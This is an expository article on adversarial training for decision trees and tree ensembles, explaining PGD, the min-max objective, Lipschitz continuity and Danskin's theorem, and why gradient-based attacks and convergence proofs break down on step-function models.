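# Adversarial training of decision trees and other non-differentiable models: what convergence requires

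## How adversarial training works and how decision trees are built

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to fool. The procedure searches for small changes to the training inputs that cause the model to get those inputs wrong, trains the model on the changed inputs, and repeats this many times. Researchers developed the method mainly for neural networks that classify images. The usual version searches by following the gradient of the model's error, a list of slopes that shows which way to change each part of the input to increase the error most.

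A decision tree puts an input through a chain of yes-or-no questions ("is the payment above 50 euros?") and returns the answer stored at the end. Its output is constant over regions of inputs and jumps at the borders between them, so it is a step function. The slope that the usual search follows is therefore zero almost everywhere. The standard proofs that adversarial training converges assume an error that changes smoothly with the input, so they do not cover trees. Whether trees need such a proof, and what could replace smoothness, depends on how adversarial training and tree building work.

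### The min-max objective

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed, within allowed limits, so that the model gets it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed why even simple linear models have them. A linear model multiplies each feature (each number that describes the input) by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose there are *n* features and the weights have average size *m*. An attacker who moves every feature by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, shifts the total by ε*mn*. With thousands of features, changes too small to notice add up to a large change in the output.

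The limit ε is called the perturbation budget. Most work lets each feature change by at most ε. This is a bound in the max norm, or ℓ∞ norm, and the allowed inputs form a box around the original. Other norms limit the straight-line distance (ℓ2), the sum of the absolute changes (ℓ1) or the number of features changed (ℓ0). The box suits trees well because each question in a typical tree tests one feature, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) note in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*.

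A norm does not always sensibly describe what an attacker can do. In *Adversarial Training of Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, Calzavara, Lucchese and Tolomei (2019) considered a loan applicant who wants a model to overestimate her income. She can add up to eight working hours a week, in steps of four hours that each use four units of her budget. She can also overstate her capital gains by up to $2,500, using 50 units per $500, or report her occupation as "other service", using one unit. No single ε describes these options, because a change of occupation has no natural size.

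Once the budget is fixed, the goal of adversarial training fits in one line. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here *x* is an input and *y* is its correct label, both drawn from a population 𝒟. The symbol θ stands for everything training can adjust, *L* for the loss (a number that measures how wrong the model is), and 𝒮 for the set of changes δ within the budget.

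In the inner maximisation, the attacker finds the allowed change that most raises the loss of a fixed model. The resulting loss is the worst-case loss. In the outer minimisation, the trainer chooses θ to make the worst-case loss small on average. If the worst-case loss is close to zero, no allowed change fools the model, whatever method the attacker uses to look for one. This property is much stronger than resistance to a list of known attacks, which is why the formula became the usual starting point.

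Training cannot average over the whole population, so it minimises the average worst-case loss over the *n* available examples. In a neural network, θ is the set of weights, while in a tree it consists of the features tested, the threshold for each split, and the leaf values.

### Projected gradient descent

Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method attacks a network in a single step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every feature by ε in the direction that raises the loss. This finds the worst input in the box exactly for logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, but only approximately for a deep network. The approximation gets worse as the box grows and the loss inside it becomes less linear.

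Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps instead:

1. Start at a random point in the box around *x*.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, leaving the weights alone.
3. Move each feature by a small amount α, up or down according to the sign of its slope.
4. If a feature has left the box, put it back on the nearest face. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times and keep the last point.

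In symbols, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

where Π is the projection. (The name says "descent" although the attack climbs, because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.) On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, Mądry and colleagues set ε to 0.3 and took 40 steps of 0.01. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they set ε to 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale and took 7 steps of 2. In both cases the steps add up to more than ε, so the projection has real work to do.

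Training alternates this attack with ordinary learning. For each small batch of examples, PGD builds adversarial examples against the current network. The training algorithm then computes a second gradient, this time with respect to the weights, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss on the changed inputs. PGD attacks the updated network on the next batch, so the attacks and the network change together gradually over many thousands of rounds.

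An ordinary MNIST network classified 99.2% of clean digits correctly, but only 6.4% after the one-step attack had altered them. The adversarially trained network scored 98.8% on clean digits and 89.3% under the strongest PGD attack tested, which used 100 steps and 20 restarts. With adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the corresponding scores were 87.3% and 45.8%, which the researchers called far from satisfactory.

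Adversarial training depends heavily on how well the inner search works. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks with the one-step attack and a large ε, the networks learned to cope with the narrow set of changes that attack produces but had no robustness against PGD. A weak attack during training can produce a low training loss while the true worst-case loss stays high.

### How one tree is grown

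The usual algorithm for training a decision tree starts with all the training examples in one group. It scores every possible split, using each feature and each threshold that separates two observed values, and keeps the best one. It then splits the two resulting groups in the same way, and stops when no split helps or the tree reaches a depth limit. Each final group becomes a leaf, whose value is typically the majority class or average label of its examples. This process uses no gradient in the input and does not adjust the tree gradually.

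Splits are commonly scored by how much they reduce Gini impurity, the chance of mislabelling a random member of a group when guessing labels at random in the group's own proportions. For example, a group might contain four payments of 10, 20, 80 and 90 euros, of which the two larger ones are fraudulent. Half the group is fraud, so its impurity is 0.5. A split between 20 and 80 leaves two pure groups and lowers the impurity to 0. A split between 10 and 20 leaves a mixed group of three and lowers the average impurity only to about 0.33, so the algorithm picks the split between 20 and 80.

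Any threshold between 20 and 80 gets the same ordinary score, because all of them sort the four payments identically, but some are safer than others. If an attacker can alter a payment by 15 euros, none of the four payments can cross a threshold of 50, but the honest 20-euro payment can cross a threshold of 25 and be classified as fraudulent.

The procedure is greedy, meaning that it takes the best split at each step and never revisits it, even if a worse split at the top would have allowed better ones below. Finding the best tree overall is NP-complete under several definitions of "best", according to the user guide of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, so practical algorithms make choices that are best locally. They are therefore not guaranteed to find the tree that minimises their loss, even without an attacker.

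### Forests and boosting

Single trees are often inaccurate, so most applications combine many of them into a tree ensemble. A random forest combines them by majority vote, or by averaging for numerical predictions. In *Random Forests*, Breiman (2001) grew each tree on its own random sample of the training data, drawn with replacement, and let the algorithm choose each split from only a small random selection of features. The trees therefore make different mistakes, many of which cancel when the predictions are combined. On a dataset of printed letters, individual trees had an estimated error of 19.8% and the forest 3.5%. The trees don't depend on each other, so a computer can grow them all at once.

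Gradient boosting builds its trees in sequence, each one correcting the sum of those before it. Friedman (2001) described the general method in *Greedy Function Approximation*. The model starts as a constant. In each round the algorithm computes, for every training example, how the loss would change if the prediction moved slightly. It fits a small tree to the negatives of these slopes, chooses leaf values that lower the loss, and adds the tree to the model. With squared error the slopes are the current errors with their signs reversed, so each new tree fits the errors that remain after the earlier ones. Earlier trees stay unchanged, and Friedman contrasts this stagewise approach with methods that readjust earlier terms whenever they add a new one.

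Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, described what became one of the most popular implementations. Write *G* for the sum of the loss's first derivatives over the examples in a group and *H* for the sum of its second derivatives. The best leaf value for the group is then −*G*/(*H* + λ). Give the group a score *Q* = *G*²/(*H* + λ), which is large when its examples call for a correction in the same direction. The gain from splitting the whole group into left and right parts is

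$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(Q_{\text{left}} + Q_{\text{right}} - Q_{\text{whole}}\big) - \gamma$$

The constants λ and γ penalise large leaf values and extra leaves. In the payments example, fraud is labelled 1 and honesty 0, and the model so far predicts 0.5 in every case. With half the squared error as the loss and both penalties at zero, the split between 20 and 80 has a gain of 0.5, equal to the entire current loss. Adding its leaf values, −0.5 and +0.5, to the old prediction gives the correct answers, 0 and 1. In practice, XGBoost shrinks each new tree's contribution by a constant factor to leave room for later trees.

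The gradients in gradient boosting are derivatives of the loss with respect to the model's *prediction*, and they exist because the loss is a smooth function of that prediction. An attacker, however, changes the *input*, and the prediction changes in jumps as the input changes. scikit-learn's *Decision Trees* guide describes tree predictions as piecewise constant, neither smooth nor continuous, and adding up many trees only produces a step function with more steps.

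### Two differences from a neural network

PGD uses the input gradient to choose its steps, and a decision tree doesn't provide a useful one. Suppose the payments tree has its threshold at 50 euros, and the attacker may change a payment by up to 5 euros. Lowering a fraudulent payment of 52 to 49 would make it look honest. But the slope of the loss at 52 is zero, so a PGD attack that starts there takes 40 steps of length zero and fails. A random start between 47 and 57 falls below the threshold three times in ten, and the attack succeeds only in those cases. A failed PGD attack is therefore not evidence that the tree is robust.

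The other difference concerns the outer minimisation. A network takes in each batch of adversarial examples through a slight change of weights. A tree normally has no such update: the algorithm grows it once, from the top down. To make use of new adversarial examples one has to grow it again, and a small change in the data can move the first split and with it everything underneath. The scikit-learn guide warns that small variations in the data may produce a completely different tree. Boosting is a partial exception, since it offers a natural pause after each round in which to attack the model built so far. Even there, later trees can only offset a badly placed threshold in an earlier one. They cannot move it. (Continuity in the input and continuity in the parameters are separate properties, and trees have trouble with both.)

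### Why trees matter in security

Decision trees are a standard choice for tabular data, where each case is a row of unrelated values such as an amount, a country and the age of an account. By Chen and Guestrin's count, 17 of 29 winning solutions published by the competition site Kaggle in 2015 used the boosted-tree library XGBoost, and the tasks included malware classification. Fraud detection and network intrusion detection often use tabular data too. Chen and colleagues describe fraud and malware detection as critical applications where large boosted-tree systems are already in use.

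These are also the fields where attackers certainly exist. Joyce, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, released a malware benchmark partly because older public datasets did not capture the evasive files that make detection hard in practice. It covers more than 3.2 million files in six formats, including malware that had evaded antivirus products, according to CrowdStrike's *EMBER2024* (2025) announcement. The 14 classifiers released with it, listed in the model card *EMBER2024 Classifiers*, are all boosted trees built with the LightGBM library. Part of the appeal of boosted trees is that they can run on modest hardware, and *Enhancing Malware Detection Using Machine Learning Models* recommends gradient boosting for machines with little memory and no graphics processor.

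### What "does it converge?" can mean

People who ask whether adversarial training converges may have any of three questions in mind, and the answers can differ for the same model.

One question is whether the attack search reaches the maximum loss. For neural networks, the evidence is experimental. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima might still exist where gradient methods would not find them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) observes that the best attacks increasingly rely on random starts, multiple restarts and other ad hoc measures, which suggests that a single run of PGD is often not enough. For a tree, there are only finitely many regions to search, so the maximum can in principle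 be found exactly, though this may take a long time.

Another question is whether the worst-case loss falls and levels off as attacks and model updates alternate, or whether fixing one weakness keeps opening another. In the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments, the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training. A loop that regrows a tree from scratch each round has no small steps to keep successive models close, so something else has to make it settle.

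The remaining question is whether the trained model approaches the best possible robust model as the number of training examples, *n*, grows. This is a statistical question because training minimises the worst-case loss on those *n* examples, while the objective concerns the whole population. Even if the attack is perfect and training no longer changes the model, the model may be robust around its training examples and fragile elsewhere. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* notes that successful methods for networks typically carry no guarantee outside the training samples, with or without an attacker.

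"Converge" has another meaning in the literature on trees. When Breiman proves that random forests "converge", he means that their error rate on new, unaltered data approaches a limit as the number of *trees* increases. The theorem doesn't involve an attacker, so small changes to the input can still easily fool a forest that has converged in this sense.

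## Continuity in the input and continuity in the parameters

Trees are not continuous, and continuity is a weaker property than differentiability. The failure of gradient attacks on trees is usually attributed to the fact that trees are not differentiable. Chen and colleagues, for example, call tree models "discrete and non-differentiable". But most modern neural networks are not differentiable everywhere either, and gradient attacks work on them.

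### Four properties a function can have

Let *f* be a function that turns an input into a number, such as a model's score or its loss.

- *f* is continuous if its output changes as little as one likes when the input changes little enough. For every input *x* and every tolerance *t* > 0 there is a distance *d* > 0 such that |*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)| < *t* for all *x*′ closer to *x* than *d*.
- *f* is Lipschitz if a single number *L* limits its rate of change everywhere, so that |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| ≤ *L*‖*x* − *x*′‖ for every pair of inputs. The smallest such *L* is the Lipschitz constant.
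- *f* is differentiable if it has a gradient at every input, which means that its graph looks flat from close enough.
- *f* is smooth if it is differentiable and its gradient is Lipschitz too.

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) uses "smooth" in this sense, as do most convergence proofs. Some papers use the word more loosely, for any function whose gradient is continuous.

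Every Lipschitz function is continuous, but a continuous function need not be Lipschitz. The square root, for example, is continuous on the interval from 0 to 1 but not Lipschitz there, because its slope grows without limit near 0. The absolute value |*x*| is Lipschitz with *L* = 1 but has no gradient at 0. The function *x*² is smooth but not Lipschitz on the whole number line, because its slope grows without limit. Like any function that is smooth on the whole line, it is Lipschitz on every bounded interval.

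A neural network alternates between computing weighted sums and passing each sum through a fixed curve, the activation function. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)), is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The ReLU, max(0, *z*), replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the ReLU a Lipschitz constant of 1 and the sigmoid a constant of 1/4, correcting the sigmoid's value of 1 in earlier literature. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives an upper limit on the constant of the whole network.

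With fixed weights, a sigmoid network has all four properties. A ReLU network is continuous and Lipschitz, but it has no gradient where one of its totals is exactly zero, so it is neither differentiable nor smooth. A decision tree with more than one leaf value has none of the four. (Some networks need a qualification. The standard attention layer in language models is Lipschitz only within a bounded region, as Luo and colleagues note. For inputs such as pixels, which have a fixed range, that is enough.)

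### Kinks and jumps

ReLU networks have kinks, where the slope of the function changes suddenly but its value does not, whereas trees have jumps, where the value itself changes suddenly.

In both models, the points without a gradient form thin borders between regions, and an input drawn at random from a continuous range has probability zero of landing on one. Counting these points therefore doesn't distinguish the models. A tree has a gradient almost everywhere, and that gradient is zero.

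When an input moves in a straight line from one point to another, the total change in a ReLU network's output is the sum of slope times distance over all the regions the input crosses, because the output doesn't jump at the borders between regions. The network's Lipschitz constant is therefore the largest gradient within any region, as *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) explains. A tree's output changes only at the borders, where this calculation doesn't measure it, so the same calculation gives a tree a constant of zero, as if its output never changed.

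The Clarke subdifferential can replace the gradient at a kink, where the gradient is undefined. It is the convex hull of the limits of gradients at nearby points, so for the ReLU at zero it contains every number from 0 to 1. The construction assumes a locally Lipschitz function, and a decision tree violates this assumption wherever its output jumps between two cells. Applied at such a border, it would give only zero, because the slopes on both sides are zero, and so would not reflect the jump.

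*An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (2020) is more exact than most papers in calling these models "non-continuous step functions". A tree's score jumps as the input changes. The final class label jumps in any classifier, including a neural network, but the network first computes a continuous score, and the attack works on a loss computed from that score.

Jumps can also lie very close together. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, studied places where the output of a boosted model jumps one way and back as a single feature rises slightly. In a breast-cancer model, they found a tiny range of one cell-shape measurement in which the predicted likelihood of malignancy dropped sharply and then recovered, with all other features fixed. Three oncologists confirmed that this was an anomaly. A Lipschitz constant *L* would limit such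 swings, but a tree has none. To move away and back within a distance *d*, a function must make one of the two moves within *d*/2, so with a Lipschitz constant the smaller move is at most *Ld*/2.

Some jumps are correct, however. If a university admits students above a cut-off grade, applicants just above and just below it must get different answers. Chandra and colleagues checked 258 robustness violations that a verification tool had found around 2,200 test points of a boosted model. In 35 cases, the training data contained differently labelled points within the same small neighbourhood. In 137, all the nearby training points had the same label, so the data did not justify the change. The remaining 86 neighbourhoods held too few training points to tell.

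### One split and one point

The smallest possible tree, with one feature and one split, shows how a jump affects an attack. It outputs −1 below 0.5 and +1 from 0.5 up. The training point is *x* = 0.45 with label *y* = −1, and the budget ε is 0.1, so the attacker can choose any input from 0.35 to 0.55. The logistic loss, log(1 + *e*^(−*y f*(*x*))), is smaller when the output has the same sign as the label.

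At 0.45 the output is −1 and the loss is log(1 + *e*^(−1)) = 0.313. The gradient there is zero, as in the payments example, so PGD started at the original point never moves and returns a worst-case loss of 0.313. The true worst-case loss is log(1 + *e*) = 1.313, which occurs just across the split, at 0.5, where the output is +1.

Now replace the tree with a ReLU network that outputs −1 up to 0.4, rises in a straight line to +1 at 0.6, and stays there:

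$$f(x) = -1 + 10\max(0,\,x-0.4) - 10\max(0,\,x-0.6)$$

This ReLU network has kinks at 0.4 and 0.6, but they make no difference to a PGD attack that starts at 0.45. There the output is −0.5, the loss is 0.474, and the slope is positive. PGD climbs to 0.55, the end of the allowed range, where the loss reaches its true maximum of 0.974. The result is almost the same for a sigmoid unit with a similar shape, 2σ(20(*x* − 0.5)) − 1, where σ is the sigmoid. PGD raises that unit's loss from 0.489 to 0.951.

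Continuity alone doesn't guarantee that PGD succeeds. If the ReLU network rises from −1 to +1 between 0.49 and 0.51 instead, it is flat at 0.45, and PGD stalls there just as it does on the tree, which is flat in every cell. Even on the network with the gentler slope, PGD stalls if its random start falls between 0.35 and 0.4, where that network is flat.

### What a Lipschitz constant buys

A Lipschitz constant supports a cruder search that needs no gradients. The attacker lays a grid of points over the allowed inputs so that every allowed input lies within a distance *r* of some grid point, computes the loss at each one, and keeps the highest. If *x*\* is the true worst input and *x*′ is the grid point nearest to it, then

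$$\text{loss}(x^*) - \text{loss}(x') \;\le\; L\,\lVert x^* - x'\rVert \;\le\; L\,r$$

where *L* is the Lipschitz constant of the loss. The grid search therefore misses the maximum by at most *L* times *r*.

In the gentler ReLU network, the output never rises faster than 10 units per unit of input. The logistic loss never changes faster than the output, so *L* = 10 is safe for the loss as well. Ten grid points, spaced 0.02 apart from 0.36 to 0.54, cover the allowed range with *r* = 0.01, so the error is at most 0.1. The best grid point is 0.54, with a loss of 0.913, and the actual error is 0.061. For the steep network *L* is 100, so the same guarantee requires ten times as many points. The guarantee holds even though PGD from the original point fails.

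The same ten points happen to find the worst case of the one-split tree, because several of them lie at or above 0.5. But they miss the worst case of a two-split tree that outputs +1 only from 0.505 up to 0.515 and −1 everywhere else. All ten points have a loss of 0.313, while the true maximum is still 1.313. A finer grid would find this cell and miss a narrower one. The error on a tree stays at the full height of the jump until a grid point lands inside the right cell, rather than shrinking in proportion to *r*, and slopes cannot determine how fine the grid has to be.

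*A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) uses this reasoning to estimate the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. Suppose that at some grid point the network's confidence in the correct class exceeds its confidence in any other by at least *g*. If the Lipschitz constants of the two competing confidences add up to *K*, every input within *g*/*K* of that grid point is assigned the same class. When the grid is fine enough for these regions to cover the space between grid points, the nearest adversarial grid point is at most half a grid cell's diagonal farther away than the nearest adversarial example. The argument uses only the Lipschitz property, so it also covers ReLU layers, which Wu and colleagues note may not be differentiable. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with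 Provable Guarantees* (2018) gives a similar guarantee for a grid over all possible inputs.

In practice the guarantee requires a lot of computation. A grid with ten values per feature has 10^*n* points for *n* features, far too many for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. The constant is also hard to find. In the gentler ReLU network, multiplying the layers' constants gives 20 although the true value is 10, because the product ignores the partial cancellation between the two ReLU terms. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) proves that it is hard even to approximate the constant to within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the number of input features, and gives an exact method based on integer programming.

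A Lipschitz constant doesn't make a network robust. If the constant is 1 in straight-line distance and an attacker may change each of 784 pixels by 0.3, the changed image can lie 8.4 away from the original, and the score can change by as much as 8.4. The constant does limit what a search can miss between the points it has tried. For trees, a search needs only one point from each reachable cell, and the number of cells is finite. Calzavara and colleagues build their training method on this observation.

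### When there is no worst input

A continuous function on a closed, bounded set always reaches a maximum at some input in the set. So does a step function with finitely many values, so some input always attains a tree's plain worst-case loss. When the attacker also takes distance into account, there may be no input that attains the maximum.

In the one-split tree above, suppose a point at 0.6 has the correct label +1. To fool the tree, the attacker needs an input below 0.5, because 0.5 itself belongs to the right-hand cell. Changes of 0.11 and 0.1001 succeed, but a change of exactly 0.1 fails. There is no smallest successful change, because the attacker can get as close to 0.1 as they like but must exceed it. The tree is therefore robust at this point for ε = 0.1 but not for any larger budget.

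Sinha and colleagues replace the fixed budget with a penalty, so the attacker maximises the loss minus γ times the squared distance from the original input. With γ = 10, an input just below 0.5 scores almost 1.313 − 0.1 = 1.213. At 0.5 the loss drops to 0.313 and the score to 0.213. Inputs of 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 score progressively higher, but no input attains a maximum because the cell that contains them excludes its border at 0.5.

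Which points have this problem depends on an arbitrary convention. For the original point, 0.45 with label −1, the harmful cell includes its border, and the penalised attacker does best at exactly 0.5. Calzavara and colleagues send an input equal to the threshold to the left instead of the right, which would reverse the two cases. The problem matters more in proofs than in software, where stepping past the border by the smallest number the computer can represent adds almost nothing to the attacker's penalty. A formula that takes the gradient at "the worst input" is valid only if such an input exists, and Sinha and colleagues assume a continuous loss in their main duality result.

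### Moving the threshold and changing the leaf values

So far the tree has been fixed and only the input has varied. The outer minimisation depends instead on how the worst-case loss changes with the tree's parameters. A tree has two kinds of numerical parameter, and the loss changes very differently with each.

Let the threshold of the one-split tree be *b* instead of 0.5, and return to the point at 0.45 with label −1. As long as *b* is at most 0.55, the attacker can reach the right-hand leaf, and the worst-case loss is 1.313. As soon as *b* passes 0.55, the right-hand leaf is out of reach and the worst-case loss drops to 0.313. Nothing happens in between. (The ordinary loss drops earlier, at 0.45. Thresholds above 0.45 and up to 0.55 classify the training point correctly but leave it open to attack.)

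Moving the threshold past the input causes the same jump as moving the input past the threshold, because the output depends only on whether *x* is at least *b*. For example, raising the input by 0.05 has the same effect as lowering the threshold by 0.05.

The worst-case loss has zero slope in *b* on both sides of the jump, so its gradient doesn't indicate where to put the threshold. Tree-building algorithms instead try a finite list of candidates. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, place their candidates at a distance of ε plus a tiny amount ν on either side of each training value. They add ν because the attack still works at exactly *b* = 0.55 but fails at 0.55 + ν.

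The leaf values are much easier to handle. Put the threshold back at 0.5 and call the two leaf values *u* on the left and *v* on the right. The attacker can reach both leaves and picks the one with the higher output, so the worst-case loss is

$$\log\!\big(1 + e^{\max(u,\,v)}\big)$$

With *u* = −1 and *v* = 1, the loss is 1.313. Lowering *v* to 0 reduces it to 0.693, and lowering *v* to −1 reduces it to 0.313. The loss falls gradually, and its slope shows which leaf value to change. The loss has a kink at *u* = *v*, where the attacker's preferred leaf switches, but no jump.

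The worst-case loss is also convex in the two leaf values, meaning that between any two settings it never rises above the straight line connecting their losses. For example, the settings (−1, 1) and (1, −1) both have a loss of 1.313, while their midpoint, (0, 0), has a loss of 0.693. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so a descent method cannot get trapped in a worse one.

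Andriushchenko and Hein prove this for any convex loss that decreases as the prediction improves. For any fixed attack, the changed input ends up in a particular leaf, and the loss is a convex function of that leaf's value. The worst-case loss is the maximum of these functions over all possible attacks, and a maximum of convex functions is convex. The proof doesn't depend on how the outputs at neighbouring inputs differ, so it holds even where the model's output jumps. Andriushchenko and Hein use the result to train whole boosted ensembles.

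The worst-case loss is also continuous in leaf values and network weights. If a change in these parameters alters the loss by at most *c* on every allowed input, it alters the highest of these losses by at most *c*. This argument fails for thresholds because any shift, however small, sends the inputs between the old threshold and the new one to a different leaf.

The min-max objective of adversarial training does not require a model to be smooth in its inputs, so it can be applied to trees. Vargo, Yurochkin and colleagues (2021), in *Individually Fair Gradient Boosting*, write that adversarial training relies on this smoothness and so cannot handle trees. That is a fair description of the gradient search for attacks, except that requiring smoothness would also exclude ReLU networks. Their method boosts trees against a worst case, using the same gradients with respect to the model's outputs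 as ordinary gradient boosting.

### Networks lose smoothness too

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, showed that the inner maximisation can also make a neural network's loss less smooth. If the ordinary loss is Lipschitz in the weights, the worst-case loss is Lipschitz with the same constant, but its gradient can jump. Their example has one weight θ, one input *x* = 1 and the smooth loss log(1 + *e*^(θ*x*)). If the attacker can change *x* by up to 0.6, the worst input is 1.6 when θ is positive and 0.4 when θ is negative. As θ rises through zero, the slope of the worst-case loss therefore jumps from 0.2 to 0.8, although the loss itself remains continuous. A larger budget makes the jump larger, and with a budget of 1.2 the slope goes from −0.1 to 1.1.

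In general, Liu and colleagues bound the change in the gradient by one term that shrinks with the change in the weights and another, proportional to ε, that doesn't. *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2021) argues that this bound does not prove the worst-case loss is non-smooth, because it ignores how the worst input depends on the weights. If the worst input is a Lipschitz function of the weights, the worst-case loss is smooth. Both are right, because the bound allows for jumps in the worst input, and the loss is smooth wherever the worst input doesn't jump.

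How far the worst-case input can jump depends on the attack. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) studies attackers who may change only a few pixels, but by any amount. Two such perturbations can be very far apart, so the gradient can change more abruptly than under the usual box-shaped budget. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with a one-step attack had a robust accuracy of 0.0%, compared with 36.2% for those trained with a 20-step attack. This was mainly because the one-step attack picked the wrong pixels, though the abrupt gradient changes also contributed.

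Leaf values resemble network weights in the outer minimisation because the worst-case loss, as a function of either, may have kinks but no jumps. Thresholds have no counterpart in an ordinary network. The table assumes a logistic loss and a bounded range of inputs and parameters.

| Model and parameter | Output as the input changes | Loss on a fixed input as the parameter changes | Worst-case loss as the parameter changes |
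|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid network, weights | Smooth | Smooth | Lipschitz, possibly with kinks |
| ReLU network, weights | Lipschitz, with kinks | Lipschitz, with kinks | Lipschitz, with kinks |
| Tree, thresholds | Jumps | Jumps | Jumps |
| Tree, leaf values | Jumps | Smooth and convex | Lipschitz and convex, possibly with kinks |

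## What the convergence proofs assume and where a tree breaks them

A proof that adversarial training converges has to justify two steps. Following the gradient in the input must bring the attacker close to the worst input, and the gradient at that input must give the trainer a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The published proofs justify these steps with assumptions about continuity, smoothness and curvature. A tree violates the assumptions behind the attacker's step. Whether it violates those behind the trainer's step depends on whether the trainer adjusts leaf values or thresholds.

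### Danskin's theorem

For a model with parameters θ, ℓ(θ, δ) is the loss on one training example after a change δ to the input, and the worst-case loss φ(θ) is its highest value over all allowed changes. When the trainer adjusts θ slightly, the loss at the current worst input changes, and a different input may become the worst. Danskin's theorem shows when the trainer can ignore this shift of the worst input. Roughly, a small allowed move away from the worst input cannot raise the loss to first order, so a slight shift of the worst input does not affect the first-order change in φ.

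In the version that Cevher (2023), in *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, presents to students, the theorem has three premises:

- The set of allowed changes is compact, which for a box means that it is bounded and includes its faces.
- The loss is continuous in θ and δ together.
- For every δ the loss has a gradient in θ, and this gradient varies continuously with θ and δ.

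Under these premises, the rate at which φ changes as θ moves in a direction *d* is

$$D\varphi(\theta; d) = \max_{\delta^*\in S^*(\theta)} \big\langle d,\ \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta, \delta^*)\big\rangle$$

where *S*\*(θ) is the set of all worst changes and the angle brackets denote an inner product. If there is only one worst change δ\*, then φ has an ordinary gradient, and it equals ∇<sub>θ</sub>ℓ(θ, δ\*). Neural-network training relies on this formula whenever it runs an attack and then differentiates the loss with the attack held fixed.

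Compactness and continuity guarantee that a worst change exists, and that the worst changes for nearby values of θ lie close to worst changes for θ itself. Compactness can fail even for neural networks. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) lets the attacker choose a probability distribution over changes instead of a single change. This set of distributions may not be compact, so the theorem applies only under extra assumptions.

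The one-split tree from the previous section breaks the continuity assumption, because its loss jumps when δ carries the input across the border. Danskin's theorem still applies to the leaf values, however. The output depends only on which cell contains the changed input, so the attacker effectively chooses from a finite set of reachable cells. A finite set is compact, any function on it is continuous, and within each cell the loss is a smooth function of the leaf value. With leaf values *u* = −1 and *v* = 1, and the training point at 0.45 with label −1, the right-hand cell gives the highest loss, and the gradient of the worst-case loss in (*u*, *v*) is (0, 0.731).

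Nothing similar works for the threshold, because the loss jumps as the threshold passes the changed input and has zero slope everywhere else.

### When the attack misses the worst input

Danskin's theorem uses the gradient at an exact maximum, which PGD does not guarantee to find. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem "does not strictly apply" for this reason, although adversarial training still gives good robustness in experiments. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) restates an older, more general version of the theorem for losses that are only locally Lipschitz. It also warns that the gradient at a wrongly chosen input can be zero, which stops training.

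When an attack on a tree fails, training updates the wrong leaf. PGD started at 0.45 stays in the left-hand cell, where the gradient in (*u*, *v*) is (0.269, 0). Training therefore lowers *u*, which was already on the correct side, and leaves *v* at 1. The worst-case loss remains 1.313 however many rounds follow, even as the training loss keeps falling.

If PGD finds only a local maximum, Mądry and colleagues can still apply the theorem to a smaller set of changes on which that point is the maximum. The update then makes progress against an attacker confined to that set. For a network, this progress can be useful because the point may already be an adversarial example. On the tree, the smaller set lies inside the original cell, where every input gets the same output, so training against that attacker is the same as ordinary training.

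### Several worst inputs at once

Mądry and colleagues also drew a stronger corollary from the theorem, that the negative gradient at any single worst input, if it is not zero, is a descent direction, meaning that a small enough step along it lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) disproved this with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*.

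Cevher, a co-author of that paper, uses a small example in his slides. Let the loss be θδ with δ between −1 and 1, so that the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ gives the same loss, so every δ is a worst-case change. Suppose the attack returns δ = 1. The gradient there is 1, so the trainer lowers θ, and |θ| goes up. The step fails because the trainer used only one of the tied changes. Danskin's formula takes the maximum over all of them, including δ = −1, and correctly gives a slope of +1 in the direction the trainer moved.

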